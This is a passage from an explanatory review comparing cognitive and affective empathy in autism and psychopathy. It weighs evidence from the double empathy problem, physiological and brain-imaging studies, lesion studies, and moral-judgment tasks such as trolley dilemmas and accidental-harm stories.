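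Shah, Livingston and colleagues (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *Trait Autism is a Better Predictor of Empathy than Alexithymia*. The disagreement may depend partly on which kind of empathy is being predicted. Alexithymia could readily explain why someone does not share a feeling or cannot report sharing it. It is less clear why it would stop someone from working out what another person believes, which is where autistic people have the larger deficit. Autistic traits could therefore be the better predictor of empathy in general even if alexithymia explained most of the affective part. Findings about autistic traits in ordinary adults may also not generalise well to people with a diagnosis.

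Low alexithymia scores are hard to interpret as well, because on the usual questionnaire people who may have trouble identifying their feelings have to report how much trouble they have. It is also unclear whether alexithymia weakens the shared feeling or only the ability to name it. Kimmig and colleagues' finding on emotional reactivity is ambiguous in the same way. An autistic participant who gives unusual ratings for how he would feel at his own graduation may feel something different from other people, or may feel the same thing and not know what to call it.

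### The double empathy problem

In 2012 Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist at the University of Kent, argued that autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other because they have different experiences and express themselves differently. He called this the double empathy problem. All the explanations so far attribute the difficulty to the autistic person alone, and researchers usually test only that person when the two misunderstand each other.

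The idea predicts who will understand whom. In this invented example, viewers watch people talk about emotional events and judge what the speakers are feeling. The numbers are percentages of correct judgments.

| What is true | Non-autistic viewer, non-autistic speaker | Non-autistic viewer, autistic speaker | Autistic viewer, non-autistic speaker | Autistic viewer, autistic speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
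| Autistic viewers are worse at reading everyone | 60 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Autistic speakers are harder for everyone to read | 60 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Double empathy problem | 60 | 50 | 50 | 60 |

Most research on cognitive empathy in autism compares autistic and non-autistic viewers of the same material. In *Empathic Accuracy and Cognitive and Affective Empathy in Young Adults*, for example, McKenzie, Russell and colleagues (2022) had 29 autistic and 31 typically developing people rate the feelings of narrators recalling emotional events. If the speakers are not autistic, such a study tests only how well each group reads non-autistic people. Autistic viewers would then score lower whether they had a general deficit or a double empathy problem, in which autistic and non-autistic people have trouble reading each other. Part of the large cognitive deficit in the meta-analyses could therefore come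 from a mismatch between autistic viewers and non-autistic speakers.

Non-autistic people also misread autistic people, and this two-way misunderstanding is an important part of Milton's argument. Edey and colleagues (2016) asked autistic and non-autistic people to move two triangles to act out mental states, as in the animations that Jones and colleagues used. Non-autistic viewers were worse at interpreting the animations made by autistic people than those made by non-autistic people. Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues (2025), in *Do you feel me?*, found that non-autistic viewers tracked the feelings of autistic narrators less accurately than those of non-autistic narrators. Both results fit Milton's argument, but they fit equally well with autistic people being harder for everyone to read.

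To separate these possibilities, researchers also need to test how well autistic people read other autistic people. Brewer and colleagues (2016) photographed autistic and non-autistic people posing facial expressions and showed the pictures to both groups. The autistic people's expressions were harder to recognise, even for autistic viewers, who had no advantage. This fits the second row of the table better than the third. It suggests that autistic people's posed expressions vary too much between individuals to form a shared style that other autistic people can read. However, posed expressions are a poor guide to spontaneous ones, and friends who know each other's habits might do better than strangers.

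Conversation studies test whether people communicate better with others who share their diagnostic status. In a study by Crompton and colleagues (2020), one person heard a story and told it to a second, who told it to a third, and so on through eight people. Chains of autistic people preserved as much of the story as chains of non-autistic people, while chains that alternated between the two lost more. Milton's idea predicts this result. But the study had only nine chains, three of each kind, and one forgetful person early in a chain limits what everyone after them can pass on.

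In *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025), Crompton and colleagues repeated the experiment with 311 people, and the mixed chains passed on as much information as the others. The larger study deserves more weight, so the loss in the 2020 mixed chains was probably due to chance or to some feature of that experiment. The all-autistic chains again did as well as the rest, which is evidence against a general autistic deficit in communication. Participants tended to enjoy the exchange more with people like themselves. However, retelling a story mainly tests memory and clear speech, and a person can do it well without knowing how the listener feels.

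How well people get on may depend more on liking each other than on understanding each other. *First Impressions Towards Autistic People* (2025), a meta-analysis, starts from growing evidence that observers form less favourable first impressions of autistic people than of others. Such impressions could leave an autistic person isolated and make conversations go badly. But a study of first impressions measures how much observers dislike someone, not whether they misjudge what that person feels. Scientific American goes beyond the evidence when it reports that many failures of reciprocity happen because non-autistic people read autistic people poorly.

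Livingston, Hargitai and Shah (2024), in *The double empathy problem*, object mainly to this kind of slippage. They argue that the research has a weak derivation chain, meaning the steps from the theory to its concepts, predictions and measures are loose. Researchers have used the same label for poor mind-reading, low rapport, bad first impressions and lost information, and treated evidence on any of these as evidence for the theory. Almost any difficulty between an autistic and a non-autistic person can then be counted as support for the theory. The critics think the idea could still improve our understanding of social life, but they warn that clinicians are already applying it.

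Defenders reply that this warning is faulty, both ethically and as philosophy of science. In their view, the double empathy problem describes a relationship, including how each side expresses itself and perceives the other, and deficit-based research has defined autistic people's empathy in deeply contentious ways. They have a point about double standards, since psychologists disagree about what empathy is, yet few of them think this is a reason to stop studying it in autism. But the faults of older research are not evidence for Milton's theory. The missing evidence would have to come from studies that fill all four columns of the table using the same task, with enough people and with feelings that the speakers themselves have reported.

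Even with good evidence of this kind, expressive style would explain only some of the autistic deficit in cognitive empathy, because it matters when participants judge a face, a voice or a film of someone talking, but much less in a false-belief story, where the right answer depends on who saw an object being moved.

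## Bodily and brain responses to other people's distress

Most of the evidence on affective empathy so far comes from self-report, which dishonesty and alexithymia can both distort. Sweating, heart rate and brain activity don't depend on what people are willing or able to report, so they could help to show whether psychopathy weakens the response to other people's distress and whether autism leaves it intact. But these measures are harder to interpret than a questionnaire. Sweating, for example, can show that a person is physiologically aroused, but not which emotion they feel.

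### How distress might inhibit harm

Blair proposed a mechanism that connects a weak response to distress with violence. In most children, it would work like this:

1. A boy hits his sister, and she looks frightened or starts to cry.
2. Her expression is unpleasant for him to see, and nobody has to teach him this. In the language of conditioning, her fear or sadness is an aversive unconditioned stimulus.
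3. The amygdala, a small structure deep in each temporal lobe, helps him associate this unpleasantness with its cause, which was hitting.
4. After enough of these episodes, the thought of hitting someone is itself unpleasant, so he tends to hold back.

Blair argued that in psychopathy the amygdala works poorly, and the signal from another person's distress is weak. A boy with psychopathic tendencies may know that his sister is sad but learn little from the episode. In support, Blair cited a study of "empathy induction", in which parents direct a child's attention to the victim's distress. Healthy children whose parents did this more were less antisocial, but there was no significant link among children with psychopathic tendencies.

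The mechanism requires only that the boy find his sister's sadness unpleasant, not that he feel sad himself. His response therefore counts as affective empathy only on the broader definition, which includes any feeling caused by another person's feelings.

Blair also expected the deficit to be selective. On his account, the amygdala processes fearful, sad and happy expressions, the insula processes disgust, and part of the frontal cortex processes anger, which prompts the observer to stop what he is doing. Patients with amygdala damage consistently have trouble recognising fear. About half have trouble with sadness, and few with happiness. Psychopathy should therefore mainly weaken responses to fear and sadness, and leave responses to anger intact.

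### The self-to-other model

In 2014 the psychologists Geoffrey Bird and Essi Viding proposed the self-to-other model, which describes how one person's emotion produces a matching emotion in someone else. Suppose Daniel sees his colleague crying. One system in his mind classifies her tears as a sign of sadness. Another estimates her feelings from her situation, and theory of mind can add to that estimate. These systems send input to the system that represents Daniel's own emotions, so he starts to feel sad.

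So far he has only caught her mood, as babies in a nursery do when one of them starts crying. To empathise, he must also recognise that the sadness is hers. Bird and Viding suggest that a "self/other switch" moves the focus of processing from his own state to hers.

Affective empathy could fail at several points in this model. Someone may represent their own emotions poorly, as in alexithymia. The links between other people's expressions and one's own feelings may be weak, perhaps because they never formed properly in childhood. Or the switch may rarely move away from the self. Bird and colleagues found that the insula's response to a partner's pain varied with alexithymia, which fits the first possibility.

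If Blair is right, psychopathic people should respond most weakly to other people's fear and sadness. If they represent emotions poorly in general, they should also respond weakly to joy and anger, and to their own misfortunes. If they can empathize but don't do so spontaneously, their response should improve when someone tells them to focus on the other person. Blair's account gives less reason to expect this instruction to help, although paying closer attention might strengthen a weak response.

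### Sweat, heart rate and contagious itching

Skin conductance rises when the sweat glands become more active. To measure it, a researcher passes a tiny current between two electrodes on the fingers and records how easily it flows in the seconds after a picture or sound. Robert Hare was studying these responses before he developed his psychopathy checklist, and according to *Psychophysiological Investigation of Psychopathy* (2026), he developed it because this research needed a structured assessment.

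Some early experiments tested vicarious conditioning, in which a person learns to react to a cue that signals another person's distress. Blair cites two studies from the 1970s in which psychopathic people reacted less than others, and one that did not find this difference.

In 1997, Blair and colleagues showed slides of people in distress, threatening slides and neutral slides to 18 psychopathic and 18 non-psychopathic prisoners. The psychopathic men had weaker skin conductance responses to the distress slides, but the groups did not differ significantly on the threatening or neutral ones. In 1999, Blair showed the same three kinds of slide to 20 autistic children, 20 children with learning difficulties and 20 typically developing children. Like the other children, the autistic children responded more to distress than to neutral slides.

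These studies provide physiological evidence for the standard view, but the evidence is weaker than their frequent citation suggests. With 18 men in each group, a difference had to reach about 0.68 standard deviations to be significant, so any effect found in a study of this size is probably exaggerated. With 20 children in each group, even identical averages would be consistent with a true difference of about 0.6 standard deviations in either direction. The studies also compared men only with other men and children only with other children, so they do not show that psychopathic people respond less to distress than autistic people do.

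Later results from offenders partly fit Blair's account. In *Empathic competencies in violent offenders*, about 60 offenders and controls judged the emotions in pictured scenes. The offenders were as accurate as the controls but had weaker skin conductance responses to fearful scenes (p = 0.044) and disgusting ones (p = 0.038). Blair's account predicts weaker responses to both fear and sadness, but the offenders did not show a weaker response to sadness. Neither of the differences found would remain significant after correcting for the six kinds of scene tested, and not all violent offenders are psychopathic.

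*Autonomic nervous system responses to social stimuli among autistic individuals* (2024) pools studies of automatic bodily responses. The overall difference between autistic and non-autistic people was small and not significant, which agrees with Blair's 1999 result. But the studies varied widely, and most social stimuli are not distressing. Measures of the parasympathetic system, which calms the body and slows the heart, did differ significantly. Measures that mix calming and arousing activity also differed, but only when participants had to interact socially. Autistic people may therefore react normally to a picture of someone crying but regulate their arousal differently when a crying person is in front of them.

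Contagious yawning and itching are also bodily responses that can be observed without self-report. Helt, Sorensen and colleagues (2021), in *Patterns of Contagious Yawning and Itching Differ Amongst Adults With Autistic Traits*, showed 97 students videos of people yawning or scratching while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Students with more autistic traits yawned less, and how much they looked at the eyes affected this relationship. They scratched as much as the other students, and catching an itch does not require looking at someone's eyes. Students with more psychopathic traits yawned and scratched less in response to the videos, and eye gaze did not account for the difference.

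Helt and colleagues conclude that autistic people may miss other people's signals but respond normally once they notice them. This explanation of the yawning result is reasonable and fits earlier studies in which autistic children yawned normally when researchers told them to look at the eyes. But itching is very different from grief, so the explanation may not apply to responses to distress, and several studies have found no link between contagious yawning and empathy scores.

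Pooled research on psychopathy is less helpful than it first appears. In 2025, researchers combined the eight studies they could obtain that included an emotional task and measured psychopathy with both clinicians' ratings on a version of the PCL and a self-report questionnaire. Task performance was almost unrelated to either measure, with correlations of −0.03 for clinicians' ratings (95 per cent confidence interval −0.13 to 0.07) and 0.03 for self-reports (−0.13 to 0.18). The two correlations did not differ significantly.

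This is evidence against a large, general emotional deficit in psychopathy, whichever measure of psychopathy is used. It is of little use for judging bodily responses to distress, because the researchers left out physiological and imaging data, for which there were too few studies. They also included gambling and impulse-control tasks, and a person can do badly on those while being deeply moved by a crying child.

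### Watching and being told to feel

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. Researchers use it to look for vicarious activity, which occurs both when a person has an experience and when he sees somebody else have it. People with stronger vicarious activity tend to be more empathic, according to the University of Groningen's (2013) announcement of the best-known study of this kind in psychopathy, by Harma Meffert and colleagues.

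Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men. The participants first watched video clips of hands interacting, for example one hand hurting another. They then watched again with the instruction to feel with the people in the clips. Finally, they experienced similar interactions themselves, so that the researchers could identify the brain regions that respond to a person's own experience.

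These regions responded less in the offenders than in the comparison group when the offenders simply watched, but the difference was much smaller when the researchers told them to empathise. Meffert and colleagues concluded that psychopathy reduces spontaneous vicarious responses but leaves the capacity for deliberate ones relatively normal. The university's announcement repeats the usual claim that psychopathic people "show no empathy", which is hard to reconcile with this result.

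The finding suggests that psychopathic offenders may be able to share other people's feelings but do so less automatically, as Drayton and colleagues' dot task suggested for perspective-taking. Ruth may feel nothing when she sees her colleague crying, yet be able to feel sad for the colleague when a friend asks her to try.

*Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* gives a general reason to think that psychopathic people may be able to react normally even when experiments record a weak response. Most experiments measure responses while participants passively look at pictures or listen to sounds. Psychopathic people may respond weakly in these conditions because they pay less attention to the emotional part of the picture or have no motive to respond.

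There are two reasons to be cautious about Meffert's conclusion. First, the instruction could have strengthened the offenders' brain responses by making them look more carefully, without making them feel anything. Second, the offenders may have worked out what the person in the clip felt without sharing the feeling. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* treats the instructed condition as a test of working out feelings, but calls that interpretation "somewhat speculative" because the evidence is purely neural. If working out a feeling and sharing it can produce the same brain activity, Meffert's study does not establish which of the two the offenders could do on request.

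The effect may also not be specific to psychopathy. *Reply* (Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola, 2014), by members of the same team, discusses data suggesting that autistic people's vicarious responses can also be relatively normal when instructions encourage them and abnormal otherwise. If instructions help both groups, a gap between ability and inclination does not distinguish psychopathy from autism.

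### Imagining oneself or someone else in pain

A larger study from the same year seems to contradict Meffert's. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned 121 male prisoners, of whom 37 scored 30 or more on the PCL-R, 44 scored 21 to 29, and 40 scored 20 or less. The men saw pictures of hands and feet in painful situations, such as a finger caught in a door, and in similar but harmless ones. Before each block, the researchers told them to imagine that the events were happening either to themselves or to someone else.

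When the high scorers imagined themselves in pain, they showed typical activity in the insula, the midcingulate cortex, the right amygdala and other regions that researchers associate with empathy for pain. When they imagined someone else in pain, the pattern was atypical, and responses in the insula and amygdala were weaker in men with higher scores on PCL-R Factor 1, which measures interpersonal and affective traits. Decety and colleagues concluded that imagining another person in pain does not evoke empathy in people with psychopathy.

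The different instructions may explain why the two studies disagree. Meffert's participants had to feel with the people they saw, whereas Decety's only had to imagine the injury happening to someone else, which they could do without trying to feel anything. So the studies are compatible if psychopathic people share a feeling only when explicitly asked to.

Decety and colleagues' results also help to choose between explanations of the deficit. The high scorers responded typically when they imagined the injuries happening to themselves, which counts against a general weakness in representing pain or emotion. Failure to notice the injuries does not explain the deficit either, because both conditions used the same kinds of picture. A switch that stays on the self would produce this pattern. Blair's mechanism would also fit, but the pictures do not test it directly because they showed limbs, not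 the frightened or sad faces that he regards as natural distress signals.

### Both conditions in one scanner

Eduard Klapwijk and colleagues (2016) compared 23 autistic boys, 23 boys with conduct disorder and high callous-unemotional traits, and 33 typically developing boys, all aged 15 to 19. The boys looked at angry and fearful faces. In one task they said what the person in the picture felt (cognitive empathy), and in the other they said how the face made them feel (affective empathy).

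During the cognitive task, the autistic boys had weaker responses than both other groups in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. During the affective task, the callous boys had weaker responses than typically developing boys in the insula and the inferior frontal gyrus, which is on the side of the frontal lobe. These results are roughly what the standard view predicts. But the autistic and callous boys both had weaker amygdala responses in the affective task, so a weak amygdala response to other people's emotions may not be specific to callousness, although Blair's account requires it to be.

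*Aberrant motor contagion of emotions in psychopathy and high-functioning autism* (Sun, Lukkarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar comparison in adults. In the scanner, 19 violent offenders with high psychopathic traits, 20 autistic men and 19 healthy men watched five-second films of happy, angry and disgusted expressions and listened to laughter and crying.

The researchers focused mainly on the somatomotor cortex, which controls movement and registers touch. This region should become more active if a person inwardly mimics a smile. The offenders had weaker responses there than healthy men to laughter and to all three kinds of face. The autistic men had weaker responses than healthy men only to laughter and disgusted faces. The offenders also had weaker responses than the autistic men to all three kinds of face.

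If this activity reflects the sharing of emotion, these results show that people with psychopathy share less emotion than autistic people, which is the half of the crossover missing from the pooled questionnaires and tests. However, the three groups did not differ in their responses to crying, the only sound of distress in the experiment. Crying mainly activated hearing areas, so it may not have moved anyone very much. The experiment did not include fearful or sad faces.

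The results also fit poorly with other parts of Blair's account. He thought automatic mimicry was impaired in autism and probably intact in psychopathy, but this comparison suggests the opposite. He also expected people with psychopathy to respond normally to happy and angry expressions. In Sun and colleagues' analysis of selected regions, amygdala and insula responses did not differ between the groups on any task.

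Sun and colleagues compared 19 imprisoned offenders with men who had not been to prison. Eighteen of the offenders had a history of illegal drug use. Weaker responses to faces could therefore reflect drug use, years of confinement or lower education as well as psychopathy, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a group of non-psychopathic offenders would have been useful. The offenders' average PCL-R score was 26.5, so most would not have qualified for the high group in Decety's study.

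### How consistent the brain findings are

*Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin's role*, a 2025 review, covers seven fMRI studies of responses to emotional faces. Six found weaker activity in people with more psychopathic traits. These six results don't necessarily replicate one another, because researchers can test many brain regions, several emotions and several psychopathy scores, so two studies can both find weaker activity but in different regions. One of the six found reductions for happy, fearful, sad and pained faces, in regions that varied with the emotion. Like Sun and colleagues' results, this suggests a broader weakness than Blair predicted.

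Pooling the coordinates of brain activity across studies gives a stricter test, because the studies have to agree on the location. *Emotion processing in youths with conduct problems* (Berluti, Ploe and Marsh, 2023) pooled 23 fMRI studies of 606 young people with conduct problems and 459 others. A search of the whole brain found that those with conduct problems had less activity in two frontal regions in response to angry faces. An analysis limited to regions chosen in advance also found a weaker response in the right amygdala to negative images and fearful faces, which supports Blair's account. But not all young people with conduct problems are callous, so the result may not be specific to the childhood counterpart of psychopathy.

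Other studies have found stronger responses in psychopathy, sometimes in the same regions. In *Brain Basis of Psychopathy in Criminal Offenders and General Population*, psychopathic offenders showed more activity in the insula and cingulate cortex than healthy controls did in response to violent scenes. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* describes another study in which scenes of pain produced stronger responses in the insula but weaker ones in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

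Some of these conflicts may come from combining psychopathic traits that are linked to opposite responses. In a study from the same review, participants with more interpersonal and affective traits had weaker insula responses when they imagined other people in pain, while those with more antisocial lifestyle traits had stronger brain responses. Two samples with the same average total score could therefore give opposite results, as they could for self-reported personal distress.

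### Why activity in a region is not a shared feeling

*The anatomy of empathy* notes that researchers often treat overlap between responses to one's own experience and to someone else's as a proxy for empathy. Inferring a mental state from activity in a region, known as reverse inference, is reliable only if other mental states seldom activate that region. By Bayes' rule,

P(sharing | active) = P(active | sharing) × P(sharing) / P(active)

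Activity in the insula does not by itself show that someone is sharing another person's pain, because the insula also responds to many other things, including bad tastes, pictures of disgusted faces and bodily sensations. As an invented example, suppose that the insula becomes active in 80 per cent of cases in which people share someone's pain, and in 40 per cent of cases in which they do not share it but are, for instance, startled or curious. If sharing and not sharing were equally likely beforehand, insula activity would raise the probability of sharing only from 50 to 67 per cent.

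Researchers also label brain regions flexibly. The neuroimaging review just mentioned counts the insula as a region for understanding minds when psychopathic people show more activity there, and as a region for empathy when they show less. If a region's label can change with the result, almost any result will fit the view that psychopathy leaves people able to understand others' feelings but less likely to share them.

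Brain scans also measure overlap coarsely. Each block of tissue in Decety and colleagues' images measured 3.4 by 3.4 by 5 millimetres, enough to hold roughly a million neurons, so the same block can respond to a person's own pain and to someone else's through different cells. Blair made a similar objection to a well-known study of imitation, which reported that making and watching facial expressions activated a "largely similar network". Only 12 of the study's 36 peaks of activity were significant in both conditions. Participants also saw faces in both conditions, which alone would produce some overlap.

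A bodily response that mirrors someone else's pain need not come with concern. In *The modulation of somatosensory resonance by psychopathic traits and empathy*, male students watched images of hands in painful and harmless situations while a device stimulated their own right hand. Seeing pain significantly changed the brain's response to the stimulation only in students with high psychopathic traits, who also reported less empathic concern than the others. If this change reflects shared sensation, these students shared more of the sensation despite reporting less concern, which fits Brazil and colleagues' suggestion that psychopathy mainly affects caring.

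### Evidence from brain damage

A brain scan shows which regions are active during a task but not whether the task depends on them. Studying people with damage to a region gives better evidence, because they may have lost the ability to do the task. In 2009, the neuroscientist Simone Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues tested patients with damage to either the ventromedial prefrontal cortex or the inferior frontal gyrus, along with two comparison groups.

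Patients with ventromedial damage had low cognitive empathy but relatively normal affective empathy. Patients with inferior frontal damage had the opposite pattern. All the groups took the same tests, and the patients had ordinary brains before their injuries, so the study avoids two weaknesses of Blair's comparison of psychopathy and autism. It is the best evidence that brain damage can separate cognitive from affective empathy.

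The lesion evidence for a double dissociation between cognitive and emotional empathy is still weaker than the evidence from the memory patients HM and KF, who failed memory tests. Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues took their main empathy scores from a self-report questionnaire, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index (IRI), and counted concern and personal distress together as emotional empathy. Patients with frontal damage often have poor insight into how they have changed, so a low score could reflect a changed self-image rather than reduced empathy. The groups were also small, and natural brain injuries are seldom confined to one region.

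Findings from related studies also conflict on which region does what. Blair cites a 2004 paper by Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues in which low self-reported affective empathy was associated with damage near the middle of the frontal lobes rather than damage to the inferior frontal gyrus. This is nearly the reverse of the 2009 result. Decety and colleagues cite another of the group's studies, in which ventromedial damage impaired reasoning about other people's feelings but spared what they call cognitive empathy. The ventromedial cortex may matter more for understanding emotions than for understanding beliefs, and a single cognitive score would hide this difference.

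The lesion results also do not show that psychopathy resembles one kind of brain damage and autism the other. Blair rejects frontal damage as a model of psychopathy. Patients with such damage may lash out when threatened or frustrated, but unlike psychopathic people, they are not more likely to use violence to get something they want.

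## Which component of empathy predicts moral judgment

Psychopathy and autism could serve as a natural experiment on moral judgment. If people judge an act wrong because they share, or at least respond to, the victim's distress, psychopathy should impair moral judgment and autism should spare it. If they judge by working out what everyone involved believed and intended, the reverse should be true. Researchers have looked for both patterns, although neither group clearly has one component of empathy intact and the other missing.

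### The moral/conventional task

Most of the early evidence comes from the moral/conventional task, which psychologists first used with children. In a typical version, a child hears about a pupil who pulls someone's hair and a pupil who talks in class. The researcher asks whether each act was all right, and then whether it would have been all right if the teacher had allowed it. Neil Levy (2014) reports in *Psychopaths and blame* that children as young as three say talking would then be acceptable but pulling hair would still be wrong. To pass, a person must judge harmful acts wrong even when an authority allows them, and breaches of convention wrong only when a rule forbids them.

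In 1995, Blair gave the moral/conventional task to 20 men in British secure hospitals, ten of whom had psychopathy. On his account, children learn that hitting is wrong because the victim's distress is unpleasant to see. He therefore expected the psychopathic men to treat hitting like talking in class, as wrong only because somebody forbids it. They did fail to separate the two kinds of act, but because they tended to say that even conventional acts like talking in class would be wrong if the authorities allowed them.

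Blair suggested that the psychopathic men wanted to show that their treatment had worked. A man hoping for release might condemn every violation to be safe, whether or not he could tell moral rules from conventional ones. Blair also found that they were less likely to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong. That finding is harder to explain as an attempt to impress, but it comes from only ten men.

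Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, redesigned the task so that condemning everything would no longer help. They told 109 offenders how many of the listed acts other people considered wrong even without a rule against them, then asked them to identify those acts. Total psychopathy scores did not predict performance, but IQ and some narrower facets of psychopathy did. Even if the correlation with the total score was zero in this sample, the true correlation could be as large as about 0.19 in either direction. The result therefore rules out a failure as marked as the one Blair reported, but not a small deficit.

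The redesign also changed the question. Blair asked the men for their own views, while Aharoni and colleagues tested whether offenders knew what other people think. A man may know that most people would consider hitting wrong even if the rules allowed it, without believing this himself.

In 1996, Blair found that autistic children separated moral from conventional transgressions on the original task, including those who failed false-belief tests. This is good evidence that the most basic moral judgments do not depend on theory of mind, since a child can see that pulling hair hurts without representing anyone's beliefs. *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments* cites several later studies of autistic children and adults with the same result. Callousness may matter more than autism here, because in Rogers and colleagues' small "double hit" study, the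 autistic boys who did worse on the task were those with high callous-unemotional traits.

These results seem to favour Blair's account, on which moral judgment depends on a response to other people's distress. But Alan Leslie, Ron Mallon and Jennifer DiCorcia showed in 2006 that distress alone is not enough. They told autistic and typically developing children a story about a "cry baby". Two children each have a cookie, and one of them wants both. She cries when the other child eats his own. Both groups said that he had done nothing wrong. So children must also have some idea of what each person is entitled to, and autistic children seem to have it.

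Autistic people who pass the task may not reach their verdicts in the usual way. In 2011, Tiziana Zalla and colleagues found that autistic adults distinguished moral from conventional transgressions but rated disgusting acts as no less serious than harmful ones. They also had difficulty citing harm to the victim when explaining why a moral transgression was wrong. A person could pass by learning which acts people condemn most strongly, without understanding why.

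### Moral dilemmas

Trolley problems are another common test. A runaway train will kill five people. In the switch dilemma, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop it is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Most people would flip the switch but not push the man, even though one person dies to save five in both cases. A popular explanation is that the thought of pushing someone to his death provokes an emotional reaction that the thought of flipping a switch mostly does not. If so, people with psychopathy should be more willing to push.

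Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men without convictions. All three groups accepted harm at a distance more readily than hands-on harm, and they did not differ significantly in how much harm they accepted. Unlike the other two groups, the psychopathic men showed no significant rise in the stress hormone cortisol during a stressful test. Cima and colleagues therefore argued that these men had flat emotions but normal moral judgment, which would rule out the strong view that emotion is necessary for judging moral dilemmas.

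The sample is too small for that conclusion. With 14 men in one group and 35 in the other, the study had about a one in three chance of detecting a true difference of half a standard deviation. Some raw differences were in the predicted direction. In four of the 11 dilemmas where hands-on harm would benefit other people, the psychopathic men were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to accept the harm. IQ scores were available for only 20 of the 37 offenders.

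Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled 23 studies of 4,376 people. The studies used either dilemmas or tests based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. These tests include questions such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and which considerations matter most in deciding. People score higher for appealing to general principles such as human rights, and lower for appealing to self-interest. Marshall and colleagues separately pooled studies that used a questionnaire on how much considerations such as harm, fairness and purity matter to people's moral judgments.

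| Measure | Correlation with psychopathy |
|---|---|
| Dilemmas: accepting the sacrifice | 0.16 |
| Kohlberg tests: less advanced reasoning | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Dilemmas and Kohlberg tests combined | 0.14 |
| Combined, published studies only | 0.18 |
| Combined, unpublished studies only | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Questionnaire: weight given to harm | −0.26 |

The combined correlation of 0.14 is about as weak as the one Song and colleagues found between psychopathy and theory-of-mind tests. Even this may be too high, since the unpublished studies found almost no correlation. However, the difference between published and unpublished studies fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). The individual results also varied widely. The data do not support the idea that psychopathic people generally lack moral understanding.

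The strongest correlation in the table is between psychopathic traits and the weight people give to harm. This measure is the closest to empathic concern, because people report on the questionnaire how much it matters to them whether somebody suffered. The correlation may therefore be further evidence that people with more psychopathic traits report caring less, and add little about whether they understand morality.

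Dilemmas have a deeper problem, because Marshall and colleagues had to count every willingness to sacrifice one person as a sign of abnormal judgment. A utilitarian philosopher would also push the man. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes a method that separates several reasons for the same answer. Its CNI model gives each person three parameters: C, the probability that consequences determine the response; N, the probability that a moral norm determines it if consequences do not; and I, the probability of choosing to do nothing if neither does. In the footbridge dilemma, consequences favour pushing and the norm against killing forbids it, so

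P(push) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Suppose that an ordinary person has C = 0.3, N = 0.4 and I = 0.5, and so pushes with a probability of 0.51. Someone who cares more about saving lives might have C = 0.5 and the same N and I, which raises the probability to 0.65. Someone who ignores the norm against killing, with N = 0 and the ordinary person's C and I, also has a probability of 0.65. Researchers cannot distinguish these last two people with a single dilemma, but they can by adding versions in which the sacrifice would save too few people to be worthwhile, or in which the norm requires action. With this method, psychopathy is associated with weaker sensitivity to moral norms, a less flattering explanation than greater concern for saving lives.

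Dilemmas may also involve the wrong kind of harm, since they usually describe deaths, while Blair's account is about fear and sadness. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, Cardinale and Marsh (2015) found that psychopathic traits in community samples had more effect on judgments about frightening somebody than on judgments about causing physical harm. If this holds up in offenders, weak responses to distress do affect moral judgment, but mainly where distress is the only thing wrong with the act, because people can know that murder is wrong without imagining the victim's fear.

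### The poisoned coffee

Accidental harm is a more revealing case, and researchers have given largely the same stories about it to autistic adults and psychopathic offenders. In one story, Grace and her friend are touring a chemical plant. Grace pours some coffee, and her friend asks for sugar. There is a container of white powder next to the machine. The story has four versions:

- **Accident:** the label says "sugar" and Grace believes it, but the powder is poison. Her friend dies.
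- **Attempted harm:** the label says "toxic" and Grace believes it, but the powder is sugar. Her friend is fine.
- **Intentional harm:** Grace believes that the powder is poison, and it is. Her friend dies.
- **Neutral act:** Grace believes that the powder is sugar, and it is. Her friend is fine.

In 2011, Joseph Moran and colleagues gave stories of this kind to 13 autistic adults and a comparison group. The autistic adults had already done as well as others on a false-belief test. The comparison group judged attempted poisoning to be worse than accidental poisoning, but the autistic adults did not reliably distinguish between the two. The autistic adults judged accidents more harshly than the comparison group did, and the groups did not differ on the other three versions. Moran and colleagues concluded that the autistic adults gave too little weight to innocent intentions and so relied more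 on the outcome.

In *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents* (2012), Young, Koenigs and colleagues gave the task to 20 prisoners with PCL-R scores of 30 or more and 25 with scores of 20 or less. Each man read 48 stories, each in one of its four versions, and rated the act from 1 (morally forbidden) to 7 (morally acceptable).

| Average rating | Non-psychopathic prisoners | Psychopathic prisoners |
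|---|---|---|
| Intentional harm | 1.40 | 1.37 |
| Attempted harm | 2.41 | 2.40 |
| Accident | 3.84 | 4.63 |
| Neutral act | 6.02 | 6.17 |

The psychopathic prisoners were more lenient about accidents by 0.79 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations, and the two groups were nearly identical on everything else. Each result seems to follow from a different component of empathy. To judge Grace, people have to weigh her friend's death against her innocent belief. A person who feels little for the friend will be lenient, and a person who overlooks what Grace believed will be harsh.

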